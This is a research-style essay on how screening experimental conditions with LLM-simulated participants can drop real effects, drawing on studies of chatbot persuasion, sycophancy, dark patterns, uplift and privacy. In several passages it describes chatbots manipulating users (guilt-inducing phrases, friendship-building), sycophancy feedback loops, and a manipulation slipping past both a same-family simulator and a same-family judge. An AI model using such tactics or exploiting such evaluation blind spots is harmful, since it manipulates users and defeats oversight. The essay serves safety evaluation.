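Screening is more likely to discard weaker versions. A version one standard deviation above average, which moves people by about 3.5 points, passes a top-quarter screen 63% of the time when the correlation is 0.85 and 42% of the time when it is 0.5.

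### What drug discovery suggests

Scannell and Bosley (2016), in *When Quality Beats Quantity*, used this kind of model to study why developing drugs became more expensive even as chemists became able to make and test far more compounds. The inflation-adjusted cost of developing each new drug rose nearly a hundredfold between 1950 and 2010. In their model, each compound has a score on a screening test and an outcome in patients, and the correlation between the two is the test's *predictive validity*.

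Their model implies that when good drugs are rare, small changes in validity can outweigh large changes in the number of compounds tested. Over much of the range they examined, raising the correlation by 0.1 increased the share of selected compounds that worked more than screening ten times as many compounds did. They hypothesize that the industry used up its most valid tests, because those tests led to cures, and then relied on worse ones for the diseases that remained.

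Simulated participants also let a team screen far more candidates. The comparison with Scannell and Bosley isn't exact, because they examined searches in which at most one candidate in a hundred was any good. In the chatbot example, simulating 400 versions instead of 40 raised the average effect of the ten selected from about 2.5 points to 3.7. Raising the correlation by 0.1 would add only about 0.3 points.

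Screening more candidates, however, produces more false negatives if the number tested on people stays the same. A team that simulates 400 versions instead of forty and still tests ten keeps only the top 2.5%. At a correlation of 0.5, the chance that a version two standard deviations above average passes the screen falls from 65% to 13%. The 400 would include about nine such versions, and about eight of them would never be tested on people. Staying with forty versions and raising the correlation to 0.6 would instead increase the chance to 74%. A larger search still helps a team that wants to find one very persuasive chatbot.

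A second screen may not solve the problem either. Scannell and Bosley compared a single test that had a 0.9 correlation with the final outcome to a series of three tests that each had a 0.6 correlation. The single test found one good compound for every 14 screened, and the series found one for every 70. Adding a test could reduce the share of good compounds among those selected if its results correlated strongly with the old test's but weakly with the outcome in patients. Two language models trained on much the same text could have this relationship, so if both show no effect from version 12, that may be weak evidence that it has no effect in humans.

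### Small effects and low base rates

Hullman and colleagues point out that the conditions that make screening attractive also limit how well it works. Researchers want to screen designs because most will have no effect, and testing them all on people would be wasteful. But the effects that do exist in social science are usually small, so even a slight bias in the simulator can be as large as the effect it is supposed to detect.

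In four experiments by Manning and colleagues, a model got the direction of two out of 12 effects wrong, and both were among the smaller ones. Twelve effects are too few to prove much, but we would expect this pattern. Suppose a simulator's estimate of each version's effect, after correction for inflation, has a random error with a standard deviation of 4 points. The simulator would get the sign wrong less than 1% of the time for a 10-point effect, 11% of the time for a 5-point effect, and 27% of the time for a 2.5-point effect.

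Hullman and colleagues worry mainly that such biases will produce false positives, but a bias in the other direction can hide an effect just as easily. A bad screen can also seem accurate when few versions work. If only two of the forty versions work and the team drops thirty at random, it will lose 1.5 of the two on average, yet 95% of its decisions to drop a version (28.5 of thirty) will be correct.

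### Errors that more simulation can't fix

The survival probabilities above are averages over many versions, but the simulator may make the same error every time the team runs a particular version.

Suppose version 12 moves people by 5 points, but the simulator consistently gives it an effect of about 1 point, and the team keeps only versions with simulated effects of at least 5. With 100 simulated participants per group and a standard deviation of 17.5 points, version 12 would pass by chance about 5% of the time. With 1,000 per group, it would practically never pass, and the team would be more confident in mistakenly dropping it.

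Scannell and Bosley describe the same problem with laboratory tests. Part of a test's result reflects what will happen in patients, and part is a quirk of the test. The quirk appears every time researchers repeat the test, so consistent results don't prove the test is valid.

Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026), in *What Does Matching a Human Intervention Effect Establish?*, describe a real effect that simulation mostly missed. They reconstructed an experiment in which Americans were told that 79% of their compatriots think people in the US should try to fight global warming. The message shifted real participants' beliefs about climate norms by 0.351 standard deviations. When Claude Sonnet 5.5 answered as the same participants, the shift was only 0.065. All five models that answered these questions fell short of the human shift, and one moved in the wrong direction.

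On the chatbot example's scale, the human effect would be about 8.8 points and the Claude effect 1.6. A team with a 5-point threshold would have dropped the message. If the team had also halved its simulated effects to correct for the usual exaggeration, it would have estimated the effect at 0.8 points.

Shao and colleagues chose to emphasise this outcome after seeing the results, so it isn't a fair estimate of how often such failures happen. Simulated participants who had underestimated public support the most also changed their beliefs the most, and this relationship was almost as strong as in people. A simulation can therefore reproduce which participants respond most to a message and still badly understate the message's average effect.

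Different models can also share a weakness. The 11 models in *Predicting Effects, Missing Distributions* failed most often on the same experiment, which examined how waiting times affect what people buy. Averaging the models' results would not recover an effect that most of them miss.

The effects that a simulation misses may all belong to one class, and an overall success rate can hide this. *Recalibrating the Compass* (2025), a review of language models in social research, gives an overall success rate of 68% for the media experiments in *Using Large Language Models to Create AI Personas for Replication*, but the rate for interaction effects was much lower. These rates also count null findings that the simulation reproduced, so they don't measure only how often it detects real effects.

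An experiment's topic can matter as much as its design. Hullman and colleagues report that in the replications by Cui and colleagues, the success rate for main effects fell from 77% to 42% on socially sensitive topics such as race and gender. If all eight working chatbots dealt with such topics and the screen's sensitivity were 0.42, the team would lose 4.6 of them instead of 1.5.

### Why the losses stay hidden

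When the team tests the surviving versions on people, it learns what share of them work. That figure says almost nothing about sensitivity, as two made-up screens show:

- Screen A keeps 13 of the forty versions. About half of them work, and the screen has lost 1.5 of the eight working versions.
- Screen B keeps four versions. Two of them work, and the screen has lost the other six.

In both cases, the human study shows that about half of the selected versions work, compared with 20% of the original forty, so both screens look successful. The team would need human data on some of the versions screen B dropped to discover that it lost most of the working ones.

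Learning from experience can make this worse. If the team adjusts its prompts after each study to let fewer useless versions through, a stricter simulator will usually seem like an improvement, because the team can count the false positives it avoids but not the real effects it loses. After several rounds, the simulator could have very low sensitivity even though few useless versions get through.

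A team that looked only at the surviving versions could also underestimate how well the simulator ranks versions, while still not knowing what the screen had dropped. For example, a simulator whose results correlate at 0.85 with the true effects of all the versions would correlate at only about 0.62 among the top quarter, because those versions have such similar simulated effects.

Scannell and Bosley describe a similar problem in the drug industry. Only compounds that pass one stage go on to the next, so companies never directly measure most of the correlations between early tests and final outcomes.

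Tests on published experiments avoid this problem, because human results are available for every condition. But the rate of agreement with those results can still hide false negatives. Shao and colleagues reanalysed 156 comparisons from the archive of 70 survey experiments that Ashokkumar and colleagues had used to test GPT-4. The human result was not significant in 93 of them (60%), so a rule that always predicted "no significant effect" would have agreed with the human result in those 93. GPT-4 agreed in 91 or 110, depending on how the researchers calculated the uncertainty in its predictions. The rule has a sensitivity of zero and would drop every working condition, yet its agreement rate is about as good as GPT-4's or only moderately worse.

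A stricter analysis is more favourable to GPT-4. Shao and colleagues looked at the 84 comparisons where a prediction of zero failed a test of closeness to the human effect. GPT-4 passed in 16 of them, whereas a simulator that didn't respond to the treatments would have passed in fewer than two. So GPT-4 was picking up real effects, which the overall agreement rate would not have shown.

### How screening can narrow a field

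If many teams use the same simulator, they will tend to discard the same effects. Suppose five teams each run a small human pilot, and each pilot has a 35% chance of dropping an effective chatbot. Because the pilots' errors are independent, all five will drop it only about 0.5% of the time. If the teams instead share a simulator with the same 35% chance of underrating the chatbot, all five will drop it 35% of the time.

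The resulting studies would still look varied. Messeri and Crockett (2024), in *Artificial intelligence and illusions of understanding in scientific research*, call this kind of mistake an *illusion of exploratory breadth*, in which scientists believe they are exploring every testable hypothesis but are exploring only the ones that suit their AI tools. A team that reports having screened 400 chatbots may seem to have searched very broadly, although people talked to only ten of them.

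Researchers can narrow the range of effects they might find even before screening, when they decide which ideas to write up as conditions. Messeri and Crockett point out that when online studies became popular in social science, self-report questionnaires became more common than measures of behaviour. Simulation could encourage a similar shift. Hullman and colleagues expect simulation to suit reactions to written messages better than reactions to tone of voice or gesture, and tightly structured surveys better than field experiments. An AI safety team might then write forty text conversations and never consider testing a voice assistant or studying several months of daily use.

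These are arguments from analogy, and neither paper measures how much simulated participants have narrowed research. Still, the two routes need different remedies. A more accurate simulator would wrongly drop fewer of the forty chatbots, but it would not help with experiments that nobody proposed because a simulator couldn't run them. Messeri and Crockett likewise argue that more sophisticated models will not remove the illusion, because it comes from how scientists choose questions and whom or what they trust.

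### What a false negative means for safety

In a study of manipulation, a false negative in screening means that a harmful chatbot is never tested on people. A team might test ten chatbots, find that none moves people by more than 3 points, and advise a developer that the risk is modest. If screening had dropped a chatbot that moves people by 6 points, that advice would be wrong even though every measurement in the study was accurate.

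The harm from screening depends on whether the simulator's errors are scattered or concentrated in one class. If the forty chatbots' effects follow the bell curve used earlier, the most persuasive will move people by about 6.0 points on average. If a simulator with a correlation of 0.48 picks ten of them, the best of those ten will move people by about 5.6 points, compared with 4.6 if the ten are picked at random. So a team that wants to know how bad the worst case is may lose little by screening, because the chatbots it keeps will usually include another strong version.

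That reassurance no longer holds if the simulator fails to capture a whole strategy. Suppose the most persuasive chatbots all work by building a friendship with the user, and simulated participants don't respond to friendship. The screen will drop all of these chatbots, and the worst case the team then measures in humans will come from a weaker strategy.

When a study tests safeguards, a false negative in screening means that an effective protection is never tested on people. If screening discards a warning that would have reduced persuasion by 5 points, the team may recommend a weaker one or conclude that warnings don't help. Even if another strong warning passes the screen, the loss matters more than it would in other studies, because different warnings may protect different people and a developer might want to use several at once.

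In both kinds of study, the team should report the dropped versions as untested in humans. A simulated effect near zero is a reason to give a version lower priority, but readers could easily mistake it for evidence that the version is harmless or useless.

### What would happen without a screen

A team that can afford to test only ten of forty versions must leave thirty untested, so the simulator is not to blame for every working version that is missed. Ten chosen at random would include, on average, only two of the eight that work. The screen with a specificity of 0.80 keeps about 13 versions, and ten chosen at random from those would include about five that work. In the ranking model, even a correlation of 0.2 gives a very persuasive chatbot a 39% chance of being tested in humans, compared with 25% under random selection.

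This is a good reply to anyone who rejects screening because it sometimes drops real effects. It is weaker when the alternative is expert judgement, which is usually better than choosing at random. It also doesn't justify dropping versions that the team could have afforded to test. A screen with a specificity of 0.17 still leaves 33 of the original forty versions, and choosing ten of those at random would give the team no more working versions than choosing ten at random from all forty.

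Screening with a small human pilot would also lose real effects. The pilot in the first example, with 50 people per group, had only a 17% chance of detecting a 5-point effect. If the team kept only the versions with a statistically significant effect, it would lose 6.6 of the eight that work, compared with 1.5 for the simulated screen with a sensitivity of 0.81.

Much of that loss comes from requiring statistical significance. If the team instead ranked the versions by the same pilot results and kept the top ten, it would retain about five of the eight. It wouldn't need the control group, because subtracting the same control average from every version doesn't change their order.

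The ranking model makes it possible to compare the two kinds of screen directly. Let σ be the standard deviation of individual ratings and τ the standard deviation of true effects across versions. A simulator with correlation r ranks the versions about as accurately as a human pilot with

n = (σ/τ)² × r² / (1 − r²)

people per version. With σ = 25 and τ = 2.2, this gives:

| Simulator's correlation | Equivalent human pilot, per version | People needed for forty versions |
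|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 5 | about 200 |
| 0.48 | 39 | about 1,550 |
| 0.85 | 336 | about 13,400 |

A simulator with a correlation of 0.48 is therefore quite useful if its errors are spread randomly across the versions. A human pilot's errors are always random in this way because they come from the chance selection of participants. They also shrink as the team recruits more people, and a second pilot may pick up a version that the first underrated by chance. However, a manipulation pilot exposes all its participants to chatbots that are trying to manipulate them.

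Bickley, in his article for QUT, suggests using simulated forecasts to supplement small human pilots. The ranking model gives a rough estimate of the benefit. If a chatbot's effect were two standard deviations above average, a pilot with 50 people per version would keep it 67% of the time, and a simulator with a correlation of 0.48 would keep it 63% of the time. Combining the two would keep it 78% of the time if their errors were independent and the team weighted each source by its accuracy. But if the simulator badly underrated a chatbot's effect, adding its forecast would make the chatbot less likely to survive screening than with the pilot alone.

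## Human reactions that simulators miss in safety studies

Screening is riskiest when a simulator misses a whole kind of human reaction. Researchers have begun to look for these gaps by giving people and simulated participants the same tasks, or by comparing simulated answers with published human results. So far, simulators have ranked a few clearly different options well, but they have been much worse at reproducing how people behave when they are careless or wrong, and how a conversation changes people.

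### Good averages, poor predictions of individuals

*PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026) is the most complete comparison. It brought back 530 people from 52 countries who had rated chatbot replies two years earlier, and had each of them talk to four models side by side without knowing which was which. One was a small off-the-shelf Llama model. The researchers had trained a second on the whole group's earlier ratings, and a third on the same ratings, with an added component that learned each person's preferences. The fourth had a description of the person in its prompt. Participants discussed a subject of their choice, their values, a controversial topic and their emotional wellbeing, and ranked the models after each round.

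The researchers also simulated a twin of every participant by giving GPT-4o the person's demographics, values and own account of how an AI should behave. In the easier version, the twin read the person's four real conversations and ranked them. In the harder version, it held its own conversations first.

| | People | Twins reading real conversations | Twins holding their own |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation with the human scores of the four models | – | 0.99 | 0.98 |
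| Identified the person's favourite model | 68.8% | 40.1% | 32.3% |
| Agreement with the person's ranking (1 = identical, 0 = random) | 0.57 | 0.22 | 0.11 |
| Ranked the first-listed model best | 24.1% | 33.8% | 44.9% |
| Ranked the last-listed model best | 28.6% | 15.0% | 7.2% |

Random guessing would identify the favourite 25% of the time. The human figures for favourites and rankings measure how well people's rankings agreed with their own ratings in the same round, so they are a realistic ceiling. The accuracy figures come from 1,855 matched rounds with 497 people.

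The twins predicted individuals badly but still ranked the models well overall, because their errors mostly cancelled out. Kirk and colleagues shuffled the order of the models each time, so each model benefited equally often from being listed first. If the order had been fixed, the results would mainly have reflected that order. The correlations also rest on only four models, two of which people clearly preferred.

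In both versions, a screen that kept two of the four models would have kept the two that people rated highest. If it had kept only one, the twins reading real conversations would have picked the second-best model, which people rated only about 1.5 points below the best on a 100-point scale. This simulator was good enough for choosing between a few models by popularity.

An accurate average can hide larger errors, though. In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) asked people in the US, India, Kenya and Nigeria to complete shopping tasks, such as returning an order, with a customer-service agent built on GPT-4o. They chose 18 tasks, three at each of six simulated-user success rates from 0% to 100%, so the simulated average was 50%. US participants came close, at 45.2%. But people succeeded 30.8% of the time on tasks where simulated users had always failed, and only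 39.0% of the time on tasks where simulated users had succeeded 60% of the time.

Chance probably explains part of the first gap, since a task that fails five times in a row will often succeed in further runs. It doesn't explain the second, because the simulated success rate across all the retail tasks was about 68%, so repeat runs of the 60% tasks would if anything have gone better. Both figures are still rough, with only three tasks per level. If a team looking for tasks where the agent fails users had kept only those with a simulated success rate below 50%, it would have dropped the 60% tasks, on which US participants failed more than half the time.

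The average also hid differences between groups. The agent succeeded on 50.6% of tasks for US speakers of Standard American English and 39.4% for speakers of African American Vernacular English. Among people aged 55 and over, the figures were 52.1% and 33.4%, although the second group had only 22 participants. The simulated users spoke in one default way, so they did not reveal these gaps. Changing the model that played the user changed the agent's success rate by up to 9 percentage points.

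Seshadri and colleagues also read 45 failed conversations with real users and 45 with simulated users. Real users caused 62.2% of the failures in their conversations, while simulated users caused 40.0% in theirs. A safeguard such as a confirmation page that catches users' mistakes could therefore catch fewer in a simulation, and a team might drop it as useless. The study did not test such a page, so this is an inference.

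### What happens during a conversation

When the twins in *PRISM-X* chose their own conversation topics, they favoured general policy debates, such as remote work and universal basic income. Only people raised abortion, Israel and Palestine, UK immigration or the assassination of Charlie Kirk, which happened after GPT-4o's training data ended. The twins' conversations were also much more alike than people's. The gap was widest for emotional wellbeing, where people's conversations varied most. Piloting a study of mental-health risks with twins would therefore lose the most variety, even though unusual cases matter most in such studies.

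The twins also wrote differently from people. A language model graded users' messages from 1 to 10 for sycophancy, meaning excessive praise of the assistant and unwarranted agreement with it. People averaged 1.18 and twins 3.41. People's messages, with their typos and clipped sentences, scored 7.28 for naturalness, while the twins' scored 2.27. The chatbots responded by becoming more sycophantic and much more opinionated with twins than with people. A simulated pilot can therefore produce misleading results about the system under test as well as its users.

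Kirk and colleagues then asked whether sycophancy on one side of a conversation predicted sycophancy on the other side in the next turn. They used conversations with at least three user messages and took account of each side's own previous score. These are the changes in score that followed a one-point rise on the other side:

| | People | Simulated twins |
|---|---|---|
| Model's sycophancy, effect on the user's next message | +0.057 | +0.057 |
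| User's sycophancy, effect on the model's next message | +0.151 | −0.084 |

With people, sycophancy on each side encouraged more on the other. The simulated twins reacted to the model just as people did, but the model became less sycophantic when the twins were more so. A team piloting a study of whether sycophancy builds up in long conversations would have seen it decrease, and might have dropped the long-conversation condition.

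The loop that the simulation missed was weak. Multiplying the two human numbers gives 0.057 × 0.151 ≈ 0.009, so a one-point rise in a user's sycophancy came back to the user as less than a hundredth of a point. About 90% of people received the lowest possible sycophancy score, so the pattern depends on a minority. Nobody varied sycophancy at random, so something else in the conversations could have changed both sides. The simulation still got the direction wrong, and conversations lasting a few minutes can't show what such a loop does over months.

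People and the twins differed more in *relationship-seeking*, in which one side treats the other as a friend. When people talked with a model, each side's relationship-seeking reinforced the other's. The twins kept theirs high however the model behaved, and the model gradually withdrew. People also slightly preferred models that sought a relationship with them, but the twins did not. This somewhat supports the worry that a simulator could fail to respond to a whole strategy, such as building a friendship with the user. Screening by the twins' preferences would have tended to drop the friendlier models.

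GPT-4o's twins were too agreeable, but a simulator can also argue too much. The GPT-based simulator in Huang's study that pushed back equally often after challenges and endorsements was responding mainly to whether the assistant was right:

| Assistant's reply | Assistant's position | People who pushed back | Simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Challenges the user | Correct | 19.3% | 21.1% |
| Challenges the user | Incorrect | 23.8% | 48.8% |
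| Endorses the user | Correct | 7.2% | 16.2% |
| Endorses the user | Incorrect | 12.2% | 58.1% |

The last row covers conversations in which the user has said something false and the assistant has agreed. In one, a user argued that nothing ever falls into a black hole, and the assistant accepted part of the argument. The real user then repeated the claim, but the simulator, writing as that user, explained why it was wrong.

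The condition in which the assistant endorses a false claim matters most in a study of whether flattery entrenches false beliefs. In a simulated pilot, users would usually appear to resist, and a team could drop the condition as harmless. When Huang told the simulator to use only knowledge that the user had shown, pushback against endorsements of false claims fell from 56.6% to 41.3%, still far above the human rate. The two Claude simulators that came closer to people also pushed back more when the assistant was wrong.

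### Privacy choices and deceptive designs

Security and privacy experiments test another side of human behaviour, because people often reveal more than they say they want to. *How Well Can LLM Agents Simulate End-User Security and Privacy Attitudes* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) used 30 tests to compare 12 models with published results from 15 human studies. The models' average scores ranged from 50 to 64 out of 100.

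Those scores are harder to interpret than they look. For the 11 tests based on experiments, the score depends on r, the rate of a behaviour in one condition divided by its rate in the other, arranged so that people's ratio is above 1:

score = 50r if r is between 0 and 1, and 50 + 50 ln(r) / ln(100) if r is between 1 and 100.

The scoring formula doesn't include the size of the human effect, so an excellent simulation can get a middling score. If a manipulation makes people disclose 1.5 times as much, for example, a simulation that reproduces this perfectly scores only 54. Any score below 50 means that the simulated effect went in the wrong direction. The median score was 51.5, which corresponds to a ratio of about 1.15, so in half of the experimental tests the simulated effect was smaller than that or reversed.

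One test was based on the finding that people disclose more in a casual online quiz than in a professional-looking survey. With personas that listed only demographics, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 76, and simulated disclosure was about 11 times as common in the quiz as in the survey. With personas written around the scenario, the same model scored 1, and disclosure in the quiz was about 2% of its rate in the survey. A team studying whether a playful chatbot leads people to overshare would have kept the playful design after the first result. After the second, it would have dropped the design or even mistaken it for a safeguard against oversharing.

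Li and colleagues tested whether a visible link to a privacy policy encourages disclosure, as it does in people. Personas described by their general attitude to privacy gave false details at least 99 times out of 100 with or without the link, so a screen using them would have dropped the link. The scenario-based personas, which had reversed the other human effect, recovered this one, giving false details all 100 times without the link and 21 times with it. Bigger models didn't solve the problem, as GPT-4.1 averaged 50.4 and its smaller version 61.0. Several of the human results are more than a decade old, so some of the disagreement may reflect changes in people.

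Results are more encouraging for *dark patterns*, which are website designs that trick people into choices they didn't intend, such as a pre-ticked paid protection plan. For *SusBench* (2026), Guo, Yuan and colleagues inserted nine kinds of dark pattern into 55 real websites and gave shopping tasks to 29 people and five computer-use agents, which are models that operate a web browser. Most participants believed the designs came from the websites themselves. The table shows how often each group avoided five of the nine designs, with ranges across agents. People and all five agents avoided each of the other four at least 82% of the time.

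| Design | People | Three agents using page code and screenshots | Two agents using screenshots only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden information | 18% | 8–9% | 9–15% |
| Preselected options | 44% | 13–37% | 19–24% |
| Trick wording | 47% | 43–52% | 34–44% |
| Disguised adverts | 60% | 45–69% | 84% |
| Pop-up adverts | 86% | 93–100% | 66% |
| All nine designs | 68% | 64–68% | 62–64% |

Suppose a team had used one of these agents to choose the four most deceptive designs for a human study. Any of the three agents that read the page code would have chosen the four that people fell for most often. Either of the other two would have left out disguised adverts, which people fell for 40% of the time, and included pop-ups, which people fell for 14% of the time. Guo and colleagues found no significant difference between people and agents on any single design after correcting for the number of comparisons.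 But each figure comes from only about 30 to 45 attempts, so the study could easily have missed moderate differences.

The agents were trying to finish the shopping without playing any particular person, and they happened to resemble participants who were 18 to 37 years old, well educated and regular online shoppers. Earlier research has found that older and less educated people are more susceptible, but the study did not try to simulate them. People and agents may also have behaved alike for different reasons. Participants said that they closed pop-ups by reflex and barely read them, while some agents clicked a disguised advert apparently because their software had marked out the button without the small "Advertisement" label above it. If the reasons do differ, agents may stop resembling people when people are tired or worried.

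### A simulation that shaped a real study

Gröner and Chiou (2026), in *A comparison of human and LLM-simulated participants in a writing style task*, used a simulation to cut down a human experiment, whereas in the earlier comparisons we have to infer what a screen would have done. They studied systems that learn a user's writing preferences. A system summarised an article, the user edited the summary for a particular audience, and the system tried to learn from the edits. In the simulation, GPT-4o played both the system and the user.

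In the simulation, two learning methods needed only one edited summary to beat a version that learned nothing, and neither improved further during the remaining 19 articles. The researchers therefore gave people 10 articles instead of 20 and reduced the number of audiences from four to two.

People did not show the same benefit. One method produced no significant improvement. The other produced a significant improvement, but participants using it had mostly deleted sentences, and the researchers suspected fatigue. They concluded that neither method helped. That conclusion is too strong, because only 30 people remained, in three groups of 8 to 13, and a study that small could easily miss a real benefit.

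The study was probably shortened because of a simulator error. Gröner and Chiou found that simulated participants edited more heavily and consistently than people, so the system could learn nearly everything from a single example. For the children's audience, the simulated edits averaged 157 tokens (words or pieces of words), compared with 88 for people. A system might need many more examples to learn from people's lighter edits. If the benefit appeared only after the tenth article, the shortened study could not have detected it. The choice of audiences, which was also based on the simulation, is just as hard to check because nobody tested the two dropped audiences with people.

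The study also shows that both exclusion rules and simulation can hide low effort. Of the 46 people who finished in a plausible time, the researchers excluded 16 because they hadn't changed the first summary. That is a reasonable check on whether participants took the task seriously. But many people also accept an AI's draft unchanged at work, and a safety team studying overreliance would want to measure that. Simulated participants edited so readily that the researchers had to add a step asking whether the summary needed editing at all.

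### A simulated novice may know too much

Uplift studies raise a different problem, because the participant's ignorance is part of what they measure. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) tested 57 novices on biology questions and coding tasks, some of which allowed up to 13 hours. The novices used either several language models or only the internet. Access to the models multiplied the odds of a correct answer by about four, raising accuracy from about 5% to over 17%.

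Models working alone often did better than the novices who used them. On a molecular biology test, models alone scored 0.49 and novices with models scored 0.25. On LAB-Bench, another set of questions, the scores were 0.61 and 0.42. There were exceptions, such as Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions on which novices with models scored 0.28 and the best model alone scored 0.21.

The novices' difficulty in using the models well therefore limited uplift. They had to ask useful questions and recognise a good answer. Most tried to verify what the models told them, and about half expressed uncertainty when comparing answers from different models. A language model playing a novice may not have these difficulties, which could lead a simulated study to overestimate or underestimate uplift.

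On a test about human pathogens, novices scored 0.10 without models and 0.41 with them, and models alone averaged 0.41. If simulated novices used everything the underlying model knows, they would score about 0.41 in both groups. The pilot would show no uplift, and researchers using it to screen tasks would drop one on which the real uplift was large. If simulated novices without access could instead be made to act ignorant, but those with access still recognised every good answer, the pilot would exaggerate the uplift. On the molecular biology test, the assisted group would then score about 0.49 instead of the real 0.25.

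Zhang and colleagues didn't run simulated novices, so this is an argument about what would probably happen. Two measured results support it. Simulated Baltimore residents rarely said they didn't know a neighbourhood that most real respondents didn't know, and Huang's simulator corrected mistakes made by the people it was simulating. In studies of physical work, such as the laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues, simulated novices also can't make manual errors.

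### Why simulators miss these reactions

These studies measured gaps between people and simulators, but they say less about what causes them.

Safety training is one likely cause. Developers train models to be polite and to avoid raising taboo subjects, which fits the missing political topics in *PRISM-X*. It also fits the shopping study, where 39.2% of simulated users' messages included a polite phrase such as "please" or "thank you", compared with 19.9% of people's messages. However, neither study compared a model before and after safety training. Politeness also can't be the whole explanation, because Claude Sonnet 5.5, playing users in Huang's study, pushed back against 50% of challenges, while people pushed back against 21%. Models may tend to play reasonable people, who object when they have a good argument but rarely insult a chatbot for being right or cling to a claim after losing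 the argument. That would fit both results. If so, a pilot would be least reliable for users who are hostile, irrational or deluded.

Simulated participants also have no body, nothing to lose and no reason to hurry. When Li and colleagues asked personas whether they shredded personal documents, 754 of 759 scenario-based personas gave the most careful answer, and only one mentioned lacking a shredder. Under a different persona design, 125 of 759 mentioned such practical obstacles. A prompt can evidently bring back some everyday constraints as text. None of these comparisons tested whether it can reproduce real fear of losing money, or the loneliness that might build up over weeks of talking to a companion chatbot, so that question is still disputed.

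Even with a perfect simulation, a study can miss effects on rare, vulnerable people. Suppose one of the forty chatbots shifts the beliefs of 2% of users by 50 points and has no effect on anyone else. Its average effect is 0.02 × 50 = 1 point, so a screen with a 5-point threshold would drop that chatbot. A silicon sample of 100 would also have a 13% chance of including none of these vulnerable users. A human study that looked only at averages would have the same problem, but simulators add to it by making participants too alike.

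A team can instead simulate vulnerable users deliberately. *SimAI* (Li, Narang and colleagues, 2026) built a simulator from 516 psychotherapy case reports, representing each patient as a network of thoughts, emotions and behaviours that trigger one another. Thirty mental-health professionals and trainees interviewed the simulated patients and rated their authenticity 4.6 out of 5 on average, the highest of four simulators. The researchers then used 42 simulated users to test three chatbots in long conversations and found GPT-4o to be the riskiest.

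The researchers did not compare the simulated patients with real ones, and an expert can find a conversation realistic even if patients rarely behave that way. This matters less when the test finds a failure, because a developer can read a reply that encourages a simulated user's delusion and see that it is dangerous. But if the chatbot passes, real patients may still behave in ways that the simulator never produced. A team could therefore be much more confident using such a simulator to add conditions to a human study than to remove them.

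Events after training are the easiest gap to narrow, since a researcher can put recent news into the prompt, but that won't fix everything. When Kirk and colleagues gave each twin the person's real opening message, the twins' results were about the same as when they chose the topics themselves. Unfamiliar topics were therefore probably not the main reason the twins predicted individuals so badly.

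### When the simulator shares the chatbot's blind spots

A developer may test a chatbot on simulated participants from the same model family, and may use another model from that family to judge the conversations. Suppose the chatbot has learned a phrase that makes people feel guilty about ending a chat. If nothing in the family's training connects the phrase with guilt, the simulated participants will say goodbye without any sign of guilt and the judge will flag nothing. The pilot will then miss the manipulation, even though the chatbot seems to have passed two separate checks.

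A chatbot can develop habits that nobody designed by learning from human reactions that a simulator doesn't reproduce. In *PRISM-X*, training on people's ratings made the chatbots more sycophantic and more inclined to seek a relationship, because people rewarded both traits.

The human study won't reveal the loss, because it tests only the versions the screen kept. If the same model wrote the scripts for all forty chatbots, the problem may start before the screening, because the model will tend to write the tactics it recognises.

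This remains mostly an argument, because none of the studies here tested the same manipulation on simulators from the chatbot's own family and from another. Huang's study does show that the choice of judge can matter. When a GPT model judged whether the assistant's challenges were correct, the simulator appeared 23 percentage points more sensitive to correctness than people were. When Claude Opus 5.5 relabelled a smaller sample, the difference was 11 points, mainly because real users appeared more sensitive under the new labels. Part of the apparent gap may therefore have come from using a judge from the simulator's own family, though the smaller sample makes this uncertain.

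A simulated participant can also be right when it agrees with a model from the same family. In the writing study, GPT-4o, acting as the participant, judged that GPT-4o's summaries needed little adaptation for chief executives. People likewise rated the summaries as more suitable for managers than for children. The simulation alone could not have shown whether GPT-4o's judgement was sound or came from a habit shared by the simulated participant and the model that wrote the summaries.

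Li and colleagues trained SimAI partly on conversations with a GPT-4o therapist, then used it to test GPT-4o. GPT-4o's poor result suggests that this overlap didn't make the test lenient overall. But the test could still miss a harmful behavior that the simulated patients may have learned to treat as normal.

Choosing a simulator from another company removes the most direct form of the problem, and using several may catch more errors. But Kirk and colleagues tested Llama-based chatbots with a GPT-4o simulator and still got the feedback loop wrong. Models from different companies learn from much of the same text, and developers train most of them to be similarly polite and helpful. Every simulator a team tries could miss a manipulation that this text doesn't describe.

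## Weighing money and exposure saved against effects missed

A screen saves the cost of testing the conditions it drops, and it loses whatever the team would have learned from the ones that work. Screening pays when

D × n × c − S > M × V.

Here D is the number of conditions dropped, n is the number of people per condition, c is the cost per person, and S is the cost of the simulation. M is the expected number of real effects among the dropped conditions. V is the value of testing for one of those effects in people, allowing for the chance that the human study misses it anyway. Nobody knows V precisely, so it is easier to calculate the break-even value, (D × n × c − S) / M, and judge whether V is higher.

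### A price for each missed chatbot

For *PRISM-X*, Kirk and colleagues paid people £12 an hour for about 52 minutes, or £10.40 each. The least specific screen described earlier drops seven of the forty chatbots, including about 1.5 of the eight that work. At 400 people per chatbot, this saves 2,800 payments, or about £29,000. Before the cost of simulating, the screen breaks even if each missed effect is worth about £19,000.

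Suppose the team runs 100 simulated participants through all 41 groups under ten configurations, or 41,000 conversations. Each might use 15,000 tokens of input and 2,000 of output, counting both the simulator and the chatbot. OpenAI charges $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens for GPT-6 Sol, so a conversation costs 5 cents and the whole simulation costs $2,050. That is about £1,600 at $1.30 to the pound, which lowers the break-even value to £18,000. The larger GPT-6 Astra costs five times as much and would lower it to about £14,000. Both estimates ignore discounts for repeated text, which makes up most of the input in a long conversation.

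Session length matters more. A ten-minute chat with two ratings might take only 20 minutes in total and cost £4 per person. The break-even value would then be about £6,000.

The cost of the full study helps to put these numbers in perspective. At £10.40 per person, testing all forty versions would cost about £171,000, or £21,000 for each of the eight that work. A team that thinks the full study is worth its price should therefore reject a screen that breaks even at £18,000. A more specific screen is a much better bargain:

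| Specificity | Versions dropped | Saved, after simulation costs | Break-even value per missed effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.17 | 7 | £27,000 | £18,000 |
| 0.50 | 18 | £71,000 | £47,000 |
| 0.80 | 27 | £111,000 | £73,000 |
| 0.95 | 32 | £131,000 | £86,000 |

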